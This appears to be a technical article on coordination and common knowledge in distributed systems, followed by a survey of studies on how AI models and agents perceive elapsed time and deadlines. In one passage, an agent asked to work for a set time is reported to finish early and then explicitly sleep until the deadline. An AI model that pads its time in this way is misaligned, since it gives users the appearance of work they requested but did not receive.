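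Asynchronous systems cannot guarantee such an exact record. Chandy and Lamport's snapshot algorithm for these systems may record a global state that never occurred in the actual run, although it could have occurred in a run with the same beginning and end.

### How much nested knowledge is enough

Common knowledge includes every level of nested knowledge. Whether some finite level is enough to guarantee common knowledge depends on the agents' program.

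Let g agents follow a full-information protocol, and let d steps pass after a trigger. Ben-Zvi and Moses proved that the group has common knowledge of the trigger if Eᵐ(trigger) holds for

*m = (d − 1)(g − 1) + 2.*

Five steps after the trigger, m is 6 for two agents and 14 for four. The pigeonhole principle applies again: with this many levels of knowledge and so few time steps, some node must serve the whole group. That node is a broom, which is enough for common knowledge under a full-information protocol. m cannot be lowered, because for any d and any group of at least two agents, there is a network in which the group can reach level m − 1 without common knowledge.

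Common knowledge can come much sooner than this. Suppose both writers in the original network receive their warnings at time 1. Everyone in the group then knows about the fault, but W1 can't be sure until time 5 that W2 knows. At time 5, the writers go straight from the first level to common knowledge.

With other programs, no finite level is enough. Ben-Zvi describes a source that can reach two agents, 0 and 1, within one step. The source holds a whole number k that neither agent knows. When the trigger occurs, it reports the trigger and attaches a number to each message, as follows:

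| k | Number sent to agent 0 | Number sent to agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no message |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

The pattern continues for larger k. Suppose k is 3. Agent 0 receives the number 2, so it can't rule out that k is 2. If k were 2, agent 1 would receive 1 and couldn't rule out that k is 1. If k were 1, agent 0 would receive 0 and couldn't rule out that k is 0. If k were 0, agent 1 would receive nothing and wouldn't know about the trigger. So E³(trigger) holds, but E⁴(trigger) does not.

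If k is 1,000, the agents reach 1,000 levels of nested knowledge in one step with two messages, while the two generals would need about 1,000 successful deliveries. The agents still do not have common knowledge, so they cannot act together in response to the trigger.

This example contains a broom, since the source can reach both agents within one step. The agents don't gain common knowledge from it because the program leaves each unsure what the other has received. If the source always sent both agents the same time-stamped report, they would have common knowledge after one step.

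An asynchronous system can coordinate single agents in order, but not groups of two or more that must act at the same moment:

| Task | Knowledge required | Pattern required in a bounded-delay system | Possible in an asynchronous system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents act in order | Nested knowledge of the trigger | Centipede | Yes, with a message chain through every agent in order |
| One group acts at the same moment | Common knowledge of the trigger | Broom | No, if the group has two or more agents |
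| Several groups act in order, each at a single moment | Nested common knowledge of the trigger | Centibroom | No, if any group has two or more agents |

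## Proofs about approximate timing: what survives when clocks and deadlines are uncertain

The programs built on brooms and centibrooms need clocks that agree exactly, but clocks on separate machines never do. The resulting temporal imprecision rules out new common knowledge, so the writers cannot guarantee that they will pause at exactly the same moment.

Suppose, though, that an operator can repair the writers' records if the writers pause no more than 4 steps apart. M can then warn both writers at once, and each can pause as soon as its warning arrives. W1's warning takes 1 to 3 steps to arrive and W2's takes 1 to 5, so the largest gap is 4 steps, when W1 pauses at time 1 and W2 at time 5. The writers don't need clocks for this, and M doesn't need to include the sending time in its warnings.

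### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

Halpern and Moses define a state of knowledge for each of several weaker kinds of coordination. For actions that must happen within ε time units of each other, they start with a weaker version of "everyone knows". E^ε φ holds at a given moment if that moment lies in some interval of length ε during which every member of the group knows φ at some point. *ε-common knowledge*, written C^ε φ, is then the greatest solution of

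*X = E^ε(φ and X).*

This is the fixed-point definition of common knowledge with E^ε in place of E. The induction rule carries over in the same way.

Let ψ be the fact that at least one writer has received M's warning. Once ψ is true it stays true, and both writers know it within 4 steps. So ψ always implies E^ε ψ with ε = 4, and by the induction rule ψ implies C^ε ψ. The writers therefore have ε-common knowledge of the fault as soon as the first warning arrives.

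ε-common knowledge of a fact does not guarantee that the fact is true now, because each member only has to know it at some point in the interval. If a server goes down halfway through an interval, everyone may know at the start that it is up and know at the end that it is down. ε-common knowledge is therefore most useful for facts that stay true, such as "M detected a fault at time 0".

If delivery is certain but can take any length of time, the writers can still have *eventual common knowledge*. Its definition replaces E^ε with "every member knows φ at some time during the run". It supports tasks in which, if one agent acts, all the others must act eventually. Halpern and Moses proved that messages with unlimited delays cannot produce ε-common knowledge for any ε, so the writers could not guarantee that they would pause even within a year of each other.

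The two generals cannot achieve even eventual coordination, because their messengers may never arrive. The argument that removes one delivery at a time still works. If the last message to arrive before both had attacked were lost, along with all later ones, its sender would still attack. The receiver would then have to attack eventually too, after fewer deliveries.

The fixed-point definition also differs from the endless list in this case. If every messenger gets through, the generals eventually reach every finite level of nested knowledge of A's wish to attack, but they never have eventual common knowledge of it.

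An unreliable link can still help agents stop together. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, R2 and D2 have synchronized clocks and send each other an "OK" at every time step, as long as every earlier "OK" has arrived within one step. If one of R2's messages goes missing, D2 notices and sends nothing at the next step, so R2 notices one step later. The failure becomes ε-common knowledge with ε = 1, and both agents can stop work within one step of each other. Either agent could also stop the work deliberately by withholding its "OK", but any lost message stops the work too.

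### Clocks that nearly agree

Agents can narrow the gap between their actions by using roughly synchronized clocks. Suppose that the clocks of M, W1 and W2 run at the same rate and differ by at most 2 steps. M sends its warnings when its clock reads 0, and includes that reading in them. Both warnings arrive by the time M's clock reads 5, when neither writer's clock can read more than 7. Each writer can therefore pause when its own clock reads 7, and the two will pause at most 2 steps apart.

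Halpern and Moses call the writers' state *timestamped common knowledge*. When its own clock reads 7, each writer knows about the fault. It also knows that the other writer knows about the fault when the other's clock reads 7, and so on. If the clocks agree exactly, this is the same as ordinary common knowledge at time 7. If they differ by at most ε, it implies ε-common knowledge. If the only guarantee is that each clock reads 7 at some point, it implies eventual common knowledge.

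| State of knowledge | What the system must provide | When each writer pauses | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Delivery limits and identical clocks | At time 5 | None |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Delivery limits and clocks within 2 steps of each other | When its own clock reads 7 | 2 steps |
| ε-common knowledge, with ε = 4 | Delivery limits | On receipt | 4 steps |
| Eventual common knowledge | Certain delivery | On receipt | No limit |

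Many protocols work in numbered phases, and the phase number can serve as the clock reading instead of a time of day. Agents can then have timestamped common knowledge "at the end of phase 3", even if they finish that phase at different times.

### When agents can act as if they had common knowledge

Designers often treat a system as if all its agents moved from one phase to the next at the same instant. Halpern and Moses give a test for when this is safe, which they call *internal knowledge consistency*. Let R be the set of all possible runs. The system passes if there is a smaller set of runs, R′, such that:

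- in R′, everything the agents believe is true
- every local state that an agent can have in R also occurs somewhere in R′.

No agent in such a system can ever find evidence that its beliefs are false.

For example, suppose that agents only receive messages sent in the phase they are currently in. R′ can be the set of runs in which all the agents change phase simultaneously. In the actual run they may change at slightly different times, but each agent's history also occurs in some run in R′. If an agent in phase 2 could receive a message sent in phase 3, that history would not occur in R′, and the system would fail the test with this choice of R′.

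The test covers only what the agents can observe. Suppose the writers have no clocks, pause when they receive a warning, and believe they always pause simultaneously. They pass the test because neither ever receives evidence to the contrary. But their records don't match whenever the warnings arrive at different times. If the records matter, the designer has to count the server that holds them as an agent.

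### A separate time limit for each pair

ε-common knowledge uses the same limit for every agent, but actual limits often differ. When the writers pause on receipt, W2 can be up to 4 steps later than W1, while W1 can be at most 2 steps later than W2. *Timely Common Knowledge* generalizes the idea by giving each pair of agents a separate limit in each direction.

The paper's example is a robotic car wash. Robot L washes the left side of a car in 4 minutes, and robot R washes the right side in 6. They must finish within 5 minutes of each other so that the car can go to the dryer before water stains form. R must therefore start no more than 3 minutes after L, and L must start no more than 7 minutes after R.

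Timely common knowledge is a pair of facts, one for each robot:

- x_L: L knows that the car has arrived, and that x_R holds at some time no later than 3 minutes from now.
- x_R: R knows that the car has arrived, and that x_L holds at some time no later than 7 minutes from now.

The two facts refer to each other, so the definition takes the greatest pair that satisfies both lines. They can become true at different times. In every correct solution, each robot's fact holds when that robot starts. If each robot starts as soon as its fact holds, no correct solution with the same communication can be faster.

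Suppose each robot notices the car within 2 minutes of its arrival, but cannot tell when the other does. Each can start as soon as it sees the car, since they will then start at most 2 minutes apart. This works even though the car's arrival might never become common knowledge.

If R might take up to 8 minutes to notice the car, R could start 8 minutes after L, which is too late. L can fix this by waiting 5 minutes after it sees the car. R then starts at most 3 minutes after L, and L starts at most 7 minutes after R. If R might take 9 minutes, no fixed wait works, because the difference between when L and R notice the car can vary over a range of 11 minutes and the two limits allow only 10. The robots would need to send messages or notice the car sooner.

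*Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* treats the stricter case where one agent must act an exact time after another, such as 3 steps. It defines common knowledge over agent-time pairs, so that one agent's knowledge at time 10 can be matched with another's at time 13.

### Time gaps without clocks

L needs a stopwatch to wait 5 minutes. Dan and colleagues study agents that have no way to measure time and act only when a message arrives. Each channel has a known minimum delivery time as well as a maximum.

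In the simplest case, agent C sends messages to A and B at the same moment, and each acts as soon as its message arrives. If the message to A takes at most 3 steps and the message to B takes at least 5, then B acts at least 2 steps after A, even though A and B never communicate with each other.

A *zigzag* can establish a time gap even when A and B receive their messages from different senders. Suppose that C sends messages to A and D at the same moment, while E sends messages to B and D at the same moment. The delivery limits are:

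| Channel | Limit |
|---|---|
| C to A | at most 3 steps |
| C to D | at least 4 steps |
| E to D | at most 2 steps |
| E to B | at least 6 steps |

If D hears from C before it hears from E, B must act at least 6 steps after A:

1. A acts at most 3 steps after C sends its messages.
2. D hears from C at least 4 steps after C sends them, so at least 1 step after A acts.
3. D hears from E at least 1 step after that, so at least 2 steps after A acts. E's message took at most 2 steps, so E sent it no earlier than A acted.
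4. B hears from E at least 6 steps after E sent its messages, so at least 6 steps after A acts.

Longer zigzags add more agents like D and more senders. Dan and colleagues proved that zigzags are the only way to guarantee a time gap in this setting. If a system guarantees that one event happens at least x steps after another, every run in which both events occur contains a zigzag that establishes a gap of at least x.

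B also has to know that the zigzag exists. If B hears only from E, then for all B knows, C may not have sent anything yet and A may act far in the future. B can act safely without a message from A once D reports that it heard from C before it heard from E, provided B also knows that E sent its message to D.

Dan and colleagues suggest applying these results to computer circuits that have no central clock but do have known limits on how long signals take.

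### Acting in order when delays are random

The results so far assume firm limits on message delivery times. Many networks have no firm maximum, but long delays are rare. In *Probable Approximate Coordination*, Livshits and Moses (2023) study how quickly agents in such a network can act in order if they accept a small chance of failure.

In this example, message delays are independent and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 second. The chance that a message takes more than t seconds is e^(−t), or about 6 in a million for 12 seconds. A supervisor detects the trigger, and 99 agents must respond in order, with ties allowed. Passing a message through the agents in turn always gives the right order, but it takes 99 seconds on average.

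The faster program is called CORE. The supervisor broadcasts the trigger to everyone at time 0, and each agent acts when the global clock reads D. An agent whose message arrives after D acts immediately. If all n messages arrive by D, everyone acts at the same moment, which counts as the right order. The chance of this is

*(1 − e^(−D))ⁿ.*

For 99 agents, a D of about 11.5 seconds makes this chance 99.9%. Reducing the chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million adds about 7 seconds to D. With ten times as many agents, D grows by about 2.3 seconds, while the average time for the chain grows tenfold.

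The order can also be right by luck when messages arrive late. This happens if the k late agents are the last k on the list and their messages arrive in order. Given that those agents are late, the second condition has a 1/k! chance of holding.

If the agents accept a failure rate of 1 in a million, the chain is faster on average than CORE for teams of fewer than about 18 agents. Livshits and Moses therefore combine the two programs, so that each agent acts when the chain reaches it or when CORE would have it act, whichever comes first.

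They also give a version without a global clock. Each agent relays the supervisor's message to all the others, then averages the arrival times of the relayed messages to estimate when the trigger occurred. The agents then act one after another in short time slots, which leave room for errors in these estimates. The expected time grows roughly with the square root of the number of agents, apart from a logarithmic factor. The proof gives no useful guarantee for fewer than 115 agents. In simulations with more than 400, the clocks were almost always close enough.

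CORE does not contradict Chandy and Misra's theorem, because an agent that acts at D does not know that the agents before it have acted. CORE's success rate depends on the assumed delays. If one overloaded server delays many messages at once, their delays are not independent, and the formula no longer applies.

### Three alerts and common p-belief

Two agents who must act together can also rely on probability instead of common knowledge. In the earlier plan, General A sends B three alerts, each with a 0.1 chance of getting lost, and attacks regardless, while B joins if at least one arrives. B remains uninformed with probability 0.001 if the losses are independent, but that probability could be as high as 0.1 if a single storm could stop all three alerts.

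The attack is not common knowledge even when all three alerts arrive. B knows that A will attack, but A does not know that B knows, because A's local state would be the same if all three had been lost. Sending more alerts makes it less likely that all of them are lost, but A still cannot rule that out.

The generals do have *common p-belief*, Monderer and Samet's notion that replaces "knows" with "assigns a probability of at least p". A fact φ is common p-belief if some event E has occurred such that, whenever E occurs, everyone assigns a probability of at least p both to E and to φ. Here φ is that A attacks, and E is that at least one alert arrives. Whenever E occurs, B is certain of it and A assigns it a probability of 0.999. So the generals have common 0.999-belief that A will attack.

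Whether A should act on this depends on the stakes. Let M be the gain to each general from attacking together, and L the loss from attacking alone, compared with not attacking. A's expected payoff from attacking is 0.999M − 0.001L, so attacking is worthwhile if L is less than 999 times M. More generally, an agent that assigns probability p to the other joining in should act if p is greater than L/(L + M).

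### The electronic mail game

Exchanging more messages can make joint action less reasonable. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, shows this with two agents who each choose between a safe action and a risky one. There are two possible states of the world:

- In the ordinary state, which has a probability of more than 1/2, each agent gains M if both choose the safe action.
- In the special state, each gains M if both choose the risky action.

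An agent that takes the risky action alone loses L, which is larger than M. All other outcomes pay nothing.

Only agent 1 learns the state. If it is special, agent 1's computer automatically emails agent 2's computer. Each computer then automatically confirms every email it receives, including confirmations, until an email gets lost. Each email has a small probability of getting lost, and each agent can see how many its own computer has sent.

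Suppose agent 1 takes the safe action in the ordinary state. Then, in the only equilibrium, both agents always take the safe action, however many emails get through. In an equilibrium, neither agent can do better by changing only its own plan. Liang (2022) sets out the proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, working up one email at a time. With a 0.1 chance that an email is lost, the proof runs as follows.

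1. If agent 2 receives nothing, the state is probably ordinary, so agent 2 takes the safe action.
2. Suppose agent 1's computer has sent one email and received no reply. The email got lost with probability 0.1, while the reply got lost with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So the chance that agent 2 received nothing is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. In that case agent 2 takes the safe action. Since L is larger than M, the risky action would lose agent 1 money on average, so it also takes the safe action.
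3. Suppose agent 2's computer has sent one reply and received no confirmation. By the same calculation, there is a 53% chance that the reply got lost. Agent 1 would then be in the position described in step 2 and take the safe action, so agent 2 does too.

The same argument applies to any number of emails. An email has to arrive before its confirmation can get lost, so when no confirmation comes, it is always more likely that the email was lost than that the confirmation was.

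Common p-belief explains why three one-way alerts can work when a thousand confirmed emails do not. In the email game with these numbers, the special state is never common p-belief for any p above about 0.47. The risky action requires a p of more than 1/2, because L is larger than M. Without the automatic replies, a single email would give common 0.9-belief whenever it arrived, which is enough if, for example, L is twice M. The replies prevent this because an agent that doesn't receive one becomes less confident that its last message arrived.

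*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion for a game in which a mediator informs both agents in the same way. If messages fail rarely enough for the given payoffs, the agents can rationally take the risky action with little nested knowledge. Their ability to coordinate depends on how they communicate rather than how many levels of knowledge they reach. However, *Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic message timing and in some games with more than two players.

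In the experiment reported in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020), participants, unlike Rubinstein's agents, tried to coordinate with only shared knowledge. The paper suggests that people cannot effectively distinguish a moderate number of levels of shared knowledge from common knowledge. Agents that behave this way may succeed where Rubinstein's would not try, but may also take risks that the payoffs do not justify.

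### Common knowledge without simultaneity

Gonczarowski and Moses approach uncertain timing differently, by proposing a change to the definition of common knowledge. Their definition concerns what each agent knows when a particular event happens to it, rather than what all the agents know at one moment, as in the original.

Suppose Alice sends Bob a note by carrier pigeon, which always arrives but takes between 7 and 8 hours. When Alice sends the note, she knows that Bob will know its contents when he receives it. She also knows that he will then know that she knew this when she sent it, and so on without end. Under the new definition, the contents are common knowledge between Alice as she sends the note and Bob as he receives it.

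More exactly, we choose one event for each agent, such that the agent always knows when its own event is happening. A fact φ is common knowledge between the agents at those events if:

- every agent's event happens at some time during the run
- whenever an agent's event happens, that agent knows φ and knows that this whole description holds.

Gonczarowski and Moses show that a message creates this kind of common knowledge exactly when its sending and receipt *co-occur*, meaning that in every run either both happen or neither does. The two can be any length of time apart, but delivery must be certain, so the agents in the email game lack common knowledge under the new definition too. Friedenberg and Halpern's "action-stamped common belief", a related notion based on what agents believe when they act, does arise in the email game.

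Gonczarowski and Moses illustrate their definition with two generals who want to attack at sundown. Each needs an hour to prepare and wants to avoid preparing for nothing. Around noon, one general learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who is sure to arrive one to two hours later. The generals have no accurate clocks, but both can recognize sundown.

Under the original definition, the good conditions do not become common knowledge until sundown, when it is too late to prepare. Under the new one, they are common knowledge between the first general at the moment the emissary leaves and the second general at the moment the emissary arrives. Each general can start preparing then, and they can attack together because both see the sun go down.

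Gonczarowski and Moses also prove a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem for their new definition. Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents who start with the same probabilities must end up with the same probability for an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Agents can reach this common knowledge by repeatedly telling each other their probabilities. With uncertain delays, common knowledge in the original sense never arises, but the agents' probabilities still converge, and the new version of the theorem covers this case.

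The two definitions suit different tasks. When M's warnings are sure to arrive, the fault is common knowledge in the new sense between W1 when it receives its warning and W2 when it receives its own. Each writer can therefore pause on receipt and rely on the other to pause too. But the new definition doesn't limit the time between the two receipts, so the writers need timely or ε-common knowledge if they must pause within a few steps of each other. If they must pause at the same moment, they still need common knowledge in the original sense.

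## Experiments in which time is the only signal

The proofs assume that agents know the rules their teammates follow, so a teammate's silence has a definite meaning. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) tested what happens when players have to guess that meaning. People and AI models played a simplified version of *The Mind*, a cooperative card game in which players may not communicate.

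### The rules of the game

Two players share a deck of cards numbered 1 to 100. A game has ten levels. On level n each player receives n cards from a fresh deck, so a whole game uses 110 cards. On every level, the two players must play all their cards in ascending order.

Players see their own cards, the cards already played and the number of cards their partner still holds. There are no turns, so either player may play their lowest card at any moment, and both see it immediately. Playing a card while the partner holds a lower one is an error, and the game then automatically plays the partner's lower cards before continuing. Players may not talk or signal, so they can learn about each other's hands only from what the other plays and when.

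### A fixed wait for each card value

A simple strategy is to turn card values into seconds. Let *a* be a player's lowest card and *c* the last card played, or 0 at the start of a level. The *linear* strategy is to play *a* when the time since the last play reaches

*t = τ × (a − c),*

where τ is the player's tempo, in seconds per card value.

Suppose both players use a tempo of 0.5 seconds. The player with the 20 plays it 10 seconds into the level. The player with the 30 then waits another 0.5 × 10 = 5 seconds and plays it at 15 seconds. (If the 30 is the only card left, there is no reason to wait, and the scripted players in the experiment play it immediately.)

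If both players follow this rule exactly, they never make an error. At 10 seconds, the player with the 20 knows, in the formal sense, that the partner has no lower card, because any lower card would already be on the table. The players don't need to see each other's cards, since the rule gives every card its own time, counted from the start of the level.

If the partner instead uses a tempo of 0.3 seconds, they play the 30 at 9 seconds, before the 20, and break the order. The same would happen if the partner held any other card from 21 to 33.

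Small delays can also cause errors. If both players wait 0.5 seconds per number but one may act up to 2 seconds late, cards fewer than 4 apart can be played out of order. For example, the late player's 20 might come out at 12 seconds, after the partner's 23 at 11.5. On level 10, the players hold 20 cards between them, and the average gap between neighbouring cards is just under 5. At 1 second per number, only consecutive cards could be played out of order, but each level would take twice as long.

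Players can also adjust their tempo to match their partner's. The scripted players that did this used the rule

*new τ = 0.7 × old τ + 0.3 × (seconds since the last play ÷ gap between the two cards).*

If the partner waits 3 seconds to play a card 10 higher than the last one, its tempo appears to be 0.3. A player who started at a tempo of 0.5 moves to 0.44.

### Treating silence as evidence

The linear player with the 20 waits the full 10 seconds, although the partner's card is probably higher from the start. A *Bayesian* player instead estimates the probability that it holds the lower card, and plays as soon as that probability reaches a threshold, which Yang and colleagues set at 85%.

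The estimate begins with the deal. Suppose the partner holds *m* of the *N* cards that the player hasn't seen, and *H* of those *N* cards are higher than *k*. Then

*P(partner's lowest card is k) = C(H, m − 1) / C(N, m),*

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* cards from *N*. The player also assumes that a partner whose lowest card is *k* would stay silent for *t* seconds with probability

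*P(silent for t, given k) = exp(−(t / (τ(k − c)))^γ).*

Yang and colleagues set γ to 2, so the partner becomes more likely to play with each passing second. For each *k*, the player multiplies the two probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add to 1. The total for all *k* above the player's own card is the probability that this card is the lower one.

For example, suppose a Bayesian player with a tempo of 0.5 holds the 20 on level 1. Of the 99 other cards, 80 are higher, so the player starts 81% confident. After about 1.7 seconds of silence, confidence reaches 85% and the player plays. With the 30, the player starts at 71% and plays after about 6.7 seconds. The linear player would wait 10 seconds with the 20 and 15 seconds with the 30.

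The Bayesian player gains this speed by accepting some errors. On level 1, it plays any card up to 15 immediately, because its confidence is above 85% before the partner has had time to act. If both players hold such cards, the order is a matter of luck. A Bayesian player with the 20 also plays too early against a linear partner with the 10, who waits until the 5-second mark to play. Like the general who relies on three alerts, the Bayesian player acts on a high probability instead of knowledge.

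### How the game compares with the theorems

In both *The Mind* and the theorems about delivery deadlines, silence can carry information, as a null message does. But the game has no trigger. Both players have private information from the start, and neither knows whose card should come first. They also see every play immediately, whereas agents on a network may have to wait for a message.

### Who played, and how they experienced time

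Yang and colleagues wrote five scripted partners. Two were linear and two were Bayesian, and one of each kind adjusted its tempo during the game. The fifth played at random, with a 50% chance of playing its lowest card each second. The other four started with a tempo of 0.5 seconds.

The 150 human participants each played one game on a web page, with a bonus of up to $2 for finishing quickly with few errors. Three computer-use agents played on the same page. A computer-use agent is a program in which a model looks at screenshots and operates the computer's controls. These agents acted in real time, so the game continued while they were thinking.

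The ten text models had no access to real time. The software gave a model the number of seconds since the last card and prompted it to play or wait. If the model chose to wait, the software moved a simulated clock forward, usually by one second, and prompted it again. The simulated clock was paused while the model generated its answer. Each computer-use agent played 50 games, ten with each partner, and each text model played the same 50 deals.

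### Success, speed and strategy

Some text models made fewer errors and finished in less time than the most efficient human players. But the models' times are simulated and leave out the time they took to answer. The computer-use agents, whose times are real, could match people's success rates but took much longer.

People, computer-use agents and text models generally did best with Bayesian partners. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because they expect a partner to behave like a Bayesian one. Shorter games may also explain part of the advantage, whatever the other player expects, because at the same tempo a Bayesian partner can play a card several seconds before a linear one would.

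Yang and colleagues fitted six statistical models to the timing of each game to identify the players' own strategies. These were linear and Bayesian models with and without tempo adjustment, a random model, and one with about the same waiting time for every card. They chose the best-fitting model using a score that penalizes extra parameters.

Bayesian models fitted people best when their partner was Bayesian or adjusted its tempo. The constant wait fitted them best when their partner was random, or was linear and kept a fixed tempo. Larger AI models mostly looked Bayesian and smaller ones random, although Llama 70B looked linear and the GPT-5.6 Luna computer-use agent looked constant. A score with a heavier penalty for parameters picked the same kind of strategy in 80.3% of games.

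A model can fit a player's behavior well even if the player doesn't calculate probabilities. When Yang and colleagues asked participants about their strategy, 35 said they waited longer for higher cards, 33 said they paid attention to their partner's timing, and only 10 mentioned counting or explicit timing.

### Learning a partner's timing

People improved during the game. Yang and colleagues compared the share of cards that people and GPT-6 played too early in the first and last thirds of the game, with partners that adjusted their tempo:

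| Player | Partner | Errors in first third | Errors in last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Linear | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| People | Bayesian | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 | Linear | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 | Bayesian | 10.0% | 7.2% |

The partners' error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in the human games, so the improvement came mainly from the people. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 adapted less than people did. However, GPT-6 made fewer errors at the start than people made at the end, so it had less room to improve. It also played ten games with each partner, while people played thirty.

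People also did better in the wider comparison, becoming both faster and more accurate with two of the five partners, while no AI model did so with more than one. Most models either became more accurate by slowing down or became faster and made more errors.

### Counting prompts instead of seconds

Yang and colleagues also varied how they showed time to the text models. In some versions the clock moved in steps of 0.5 or 0.25 seconds instead of 1 second. In others the software left out seconds and showed only the number of previous decisions to wait, or a list of them.

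A player that tracks time should wait equally long whatever the step size, while one that counts prompts and always waits for five before playing would wait 5 seconds with one-second steps but only 1.25 seconds with quarter-second steps. The models' waiting times changed with the step size, which suggests that they were partly counting prompts. Larger models were generally steadier, but even the steadiest, GPT-5.6 Luna, sometimes took about as long when seconds weren't mentioned as when they were, so it may have been relying on numbers instead of time.

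A change to the surrounding software could therefore break the timing of a team of agents. Two copies of the same model might use different tempos because one's program checks for updates every second and the other's checks four times a second.

### What scripted partners cannot show

Because a scripted partner follows one rule for the whole game, researchers can identify what the other player is doing, but they can't observe what happens when both players learn. Two agents that adjust to each other might settle on a shared tempo, or each might keep reacting to the other's latest change. One human participant reported pausing between cards to make the partner slow down, which can work only if the partner adjusts.

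Scripted partners also cannot show whether two AI agents would succeed without adapting. Copies of one model might start with the same tempo, much as the models in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) often picked the same option without communicating. Agents built on different models might not have this advantage. Yang and colleagues ran games between text models but do not discuss those results separately. Such games would in any case leave out the agents' real response times.

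### Where a model's sense of time comes from

In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models judge elapsed time from the amount of text. They showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which answer had taken longer to write. Without any timing information, the models were right in 67% to 92% of cases, mostly by choosing the longer answer.

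Wang and colleagues then added token counts and false timestamps that showed the longer answer taking less time, so the correct choice was now the shorter answer. The two smallest models were right 13% and 16% of the time, while the two trained for extended reasoning scored 94% and 99%. Some models can therefore disregard text length when it conflicts with timestamps.

Models that have a clock may still fail to use it when nobody asks about time. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on whether to look something up again or rely on an earlier result. The right choice depends on how long ago the model looked and how quickly the information changes. A stock price goes out of date within minutes, but a published regulation may not change for years. No model agreed with people's choices much more than 55% of the time without timestamps,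 or more than 65% with them. Guessing gives 50%.

The models looked things up more often in longer conversations, even when they had timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models judged how old the information was by the number of turns, which resembles the counting of prompts in *The Mind*. One family of models mentioned actual timestamps in its written reasoning in less than 4% of cases. Further training on examples of people's choices greatly improved the smaller models that Cheng and colleagues tried it on.

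Models find it particularly hard to time their own work. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long each of 68 tasks would take them. GPT-5 typically overestimated by a factor of about six, and GPT-4o by a factor of almost four. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that tasks that had taken 8 seconds had taken 42. A model cannot observe its own speed, which depends on the hardware and the network as well as on the task.

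Newer agents do much better if they can find evidence of the time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long they had spent on tasks they had just finished. With the session record available, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. With timestamps and other clues removed from the record, the factor rose to 5.38 for GPT-5.6 Sol and to about 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. These agents seem to work out elapsed time from their records, so a program that trims old log entries may also make their estimates less accurate.

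### Working for a set time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. There were 222 tasks, each with three different time requests, and the agents could check a clock. An agent counted as on time if it finished within 5% of the request:

| Agent | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% |
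| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% |

When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly stopped when it considered the task finished. Most of the difference between Astra and Fable remained when the researchers ran each in the software built for the other.

Agents that finished on time had not always worked until then. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish its work and then explicitly slept. This would disappoint a user who wanted an hour's work, but a switcher should do this while it waits for a writer's deadline to pass. Acting early can break the order, while acting late only delays the response. A timer outside the model is therefore safer than asking the agent to wait, at least for agents that often stop early.

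### Meeting a deadline with another agent

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of a model negotiated a job offer and had to agree within a limit of 4, 5 or 6 minutes. The software deducted time for each message as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this rule.

When the software stated the time limit only at the start, two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%). When it also showed the remaining time at every turn, they reached a deal in 97 of 300 (32%). They could negotiate under a limit, because they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations when the limit was a number of turns instead of an amount of time.

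Sehgal and colleagues tried several ways to help:

- Reminding the agents at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency produced more deals than showing the remaining seconds. So the agents' difficulty was partly in acting on the time, not just in knowing it.
- Repeating the original limit at every turn helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest only slightly, from 2.3% to 6.7%.
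- Telling the agents to calculate the elapsed time before each move raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7% to 35.7% and GPT-4.1 from 43.3% to 55.7%, but GPT-5-mini fell from 16.3% to 14.3%.

The same display of the remaining time also affected models differently. It raised GPT-4.1 from 44.7% to 72.0%, but made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B without reasoning, which stayed near 31%. A designer therefore can't assume that two agents will respond the same way to a shared deadline just because both can see it.

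### When the world does not wait

An agent that knows the time can still act too late if it takes too long to decide. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of video game, both with the game paused while the model decided and with it running. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response, and another model, Jev, took about half a second. With the game paused, GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev in five of the six types. With the game running, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.51 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.51.

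The text models in *The Mind* played a paused game. At a tempo of 0.5 seconds per card value, a 19-second response time spans 38 card values. If the delay were always the same, a player could allow for it by starting to decide earlier. But variation in the delay would put cards out of order, as the 2-second slip did.

An agent can fail a task it is able to do because it responds too slowly. *CoworkerBench* (2026) cites a test called Gaia2, in which one model's success on time-sensitive tasks rose from 0% to 34.4% when its response time no longer counted. By default, *CoworkerBench* counts each turn as the same amount of simulated time for every model. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results cannot show whether an agent would meet a real deadline.

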